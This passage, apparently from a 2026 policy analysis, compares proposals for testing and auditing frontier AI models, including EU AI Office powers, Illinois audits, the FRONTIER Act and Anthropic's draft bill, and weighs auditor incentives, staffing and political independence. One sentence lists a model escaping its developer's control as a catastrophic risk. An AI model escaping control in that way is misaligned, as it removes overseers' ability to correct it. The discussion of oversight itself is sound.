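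An agency needs money and technical staff to make use of a right of access. On 13 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, wrote to the task force asking for CAISSI to have enough of both, for the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently, and for qualified third parties to do further tests (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). A week earlier, Cantwell had gone further in a plan of her own, which Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, summarises as mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Funding for testers seems to attract support from both parties more easily than requirements on developers do.

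The European Union can already compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act against them. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough or it suspects a serious risk across the EU, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a danger, so an investigation need not begin with a company or a politician. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

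The EU takes its list of hazards from a published law and code, which anyone can read and criticise. But each developer proposes its own level of acceptable risk, and the AI Office must protect trade secrets when it decides what to disclose. The AI Act also doesn't require the office to test a model before release. European officials would find it hard to demand access to a model that an American company used only inside its own laboratories.

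### Private auditors and Anthropic's draft bill

Auditors could do much of the testing if the government lacked the staff. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law of its kind. The audits will be less useful if they only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, because a company with a lax framework will pass easily.

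A rival model is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would also require outside evaluations and set standards for the evaluators. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. An earlier House draft would have had CAISI license the auditors and imposed penalties of $1 million per violation. Industry critics called its auditing regime "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

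Legislators also set the agenda when they decide which risks a law covers. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from those risks, as California's law does. An auditor could therefore examine whether a model might help criminals attack a power station, but the act would not require the auditor to study the model's use in lawful government surveillance.

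Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would rely on auditors and courts. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

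The word "imminent" matters a great deal. If testers found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, but the most likely attacker would still need a year of laboratory work, the danger would be foreseeable. A judge might reasonably decide it was not imminent. By the time it became imminent, thousands of people might have used the model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict would not prevent this, because the developer could hire a different auditor the next year. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to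 the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a judge independent of the president can protect companies against favouritism. Anthropic spent 2026 in litigation against an administration that had blacklisted it. Cruz also wanted judges involved. But a court could check that officials had followed a public standard and had evidence for their decision without deciding every technical question afresh. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

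After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published new principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include testing, auditing, and evaluators inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei had already conceded in September that in Anthropic's long reports on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

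Developers could pay for audits through a common fund, and a public body could choose each developer's auditor. This would remove much of the auditors' incentive to please developers, because a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

Hashim reports that both federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, would override the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York. If Congress passed either in 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin. In a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators to let states add stronger rules to a federal minimum. They also want the government to set the standards and require independent audits.

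| Proposal | Who picks the hazards? | Who pays? | Who can compel access? | Who can publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres as assessors | The NSA's director | Taxpayers | Nobody | Officials |
| Nguyen's industry body | Six companies, with outside advice | Probably its members | Nobody by law | The body; outside members can dissent in public |
| Warner's September bill | A government board | Probably taxpayers | The board | Not settled |
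| Anthropic's draft | Congress, which would name three sources of danger | Developers | Evaluators, under federal law | Not settled |
| Illinois audits | State law, perhaps with the developer's framework | Probably developers | Auditors, under state law | Not settled |
| EU AI Office | EU law and a public code; developers propose thresholds | Mainly taxpayers | The AI Office | The AI Office, within limits on trade secrets |

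The proposals differ most over what should be compulsory. They differ least over publication, and none clearly gives assessors the right to publish a finding that both the developer and the government would prefer to withhold.

### Are there enough experts?

The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because it lacked engineers, and the AI field is short of people too. A rough calculation suggests that a government would need 75 people to study five subjects at six developers all year, fewer than the technical staff of Britain's institute. This assumes that each subject at each developer would take the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, as METR's study of one subject at Anthropic did.

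Pay is the harder problem. CAISSI's whole budget of $10 million, divided among 75 people, comes to about $133,000 each, with nothing left for computing power. Frontier developers pay far more. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a federally funded research centre could recruit from the same pool as industry because it can compete for staff in ways a government office cannot. That would help only if Congress funded it. A government could also hire specialists from companies for a year or two, provided they were barred from testing their former employer's models and from negotiating a job with a company they were testing.

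### How much would testing delay a release?

Warner's 45 days would significantly delay a company that finished its model before handing it over. A model finished on 1 September could not go on sale until 16 October. If the developer instead gave the board a nearly finished version on 1 August, it could release the model on 15 September, two weeks after finishing it. But the testers would have studied a version that later changed, which is the weakness the MAX inquiries exposed. They would need to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

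Evaluators who already work inside a company could assess a model faster than a team starting from nothing each time. A fixed deadline would also help, because the developer could plan around it and a slow office could not delay a model indefinitely. The law could let the office extend the deadline once if it gave written reasons.

Compulsory approval could hurt small companies more than large ones. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes critics who warn that it would slow releases, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators' hands. Requiring approval only for models above a certain level of ability would spare most small developers, because few of them build models that can do serious harm. Those that do should face the same test as everyone else, though the government could pay for it.

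### Who would protect the tester from politicians?

Compulsion makes political control more dangerous, because an official who can demand any company's model, or delay its release, can use that power against a company the president dislikes. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's handling of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner's own bill would put the new board inside the Commerce Department, which is part of the same administration.

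Congress could give the board's members fixed terms and require seats for both parties. That would offer some protection, but in recent years the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop presidents from dismissing officials. Published standards and written reasons for the board's decisions may be more reliable, because a company that suspected favouritism could compare its treatment with its rivals' and take the evidence to court.

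Aviation has another safeguard in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft or write the rules, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. In September 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the board published a report criticising the assumptions Boeing and the FAA had made about how quickly pilots would react. The FAA could reject the board's recommendations but had to respond to them. A similarly independent investigator of AI failures, with the right to demand records and publish its findings, could examine a failure even if the developer and the official testers had missed the same danger.
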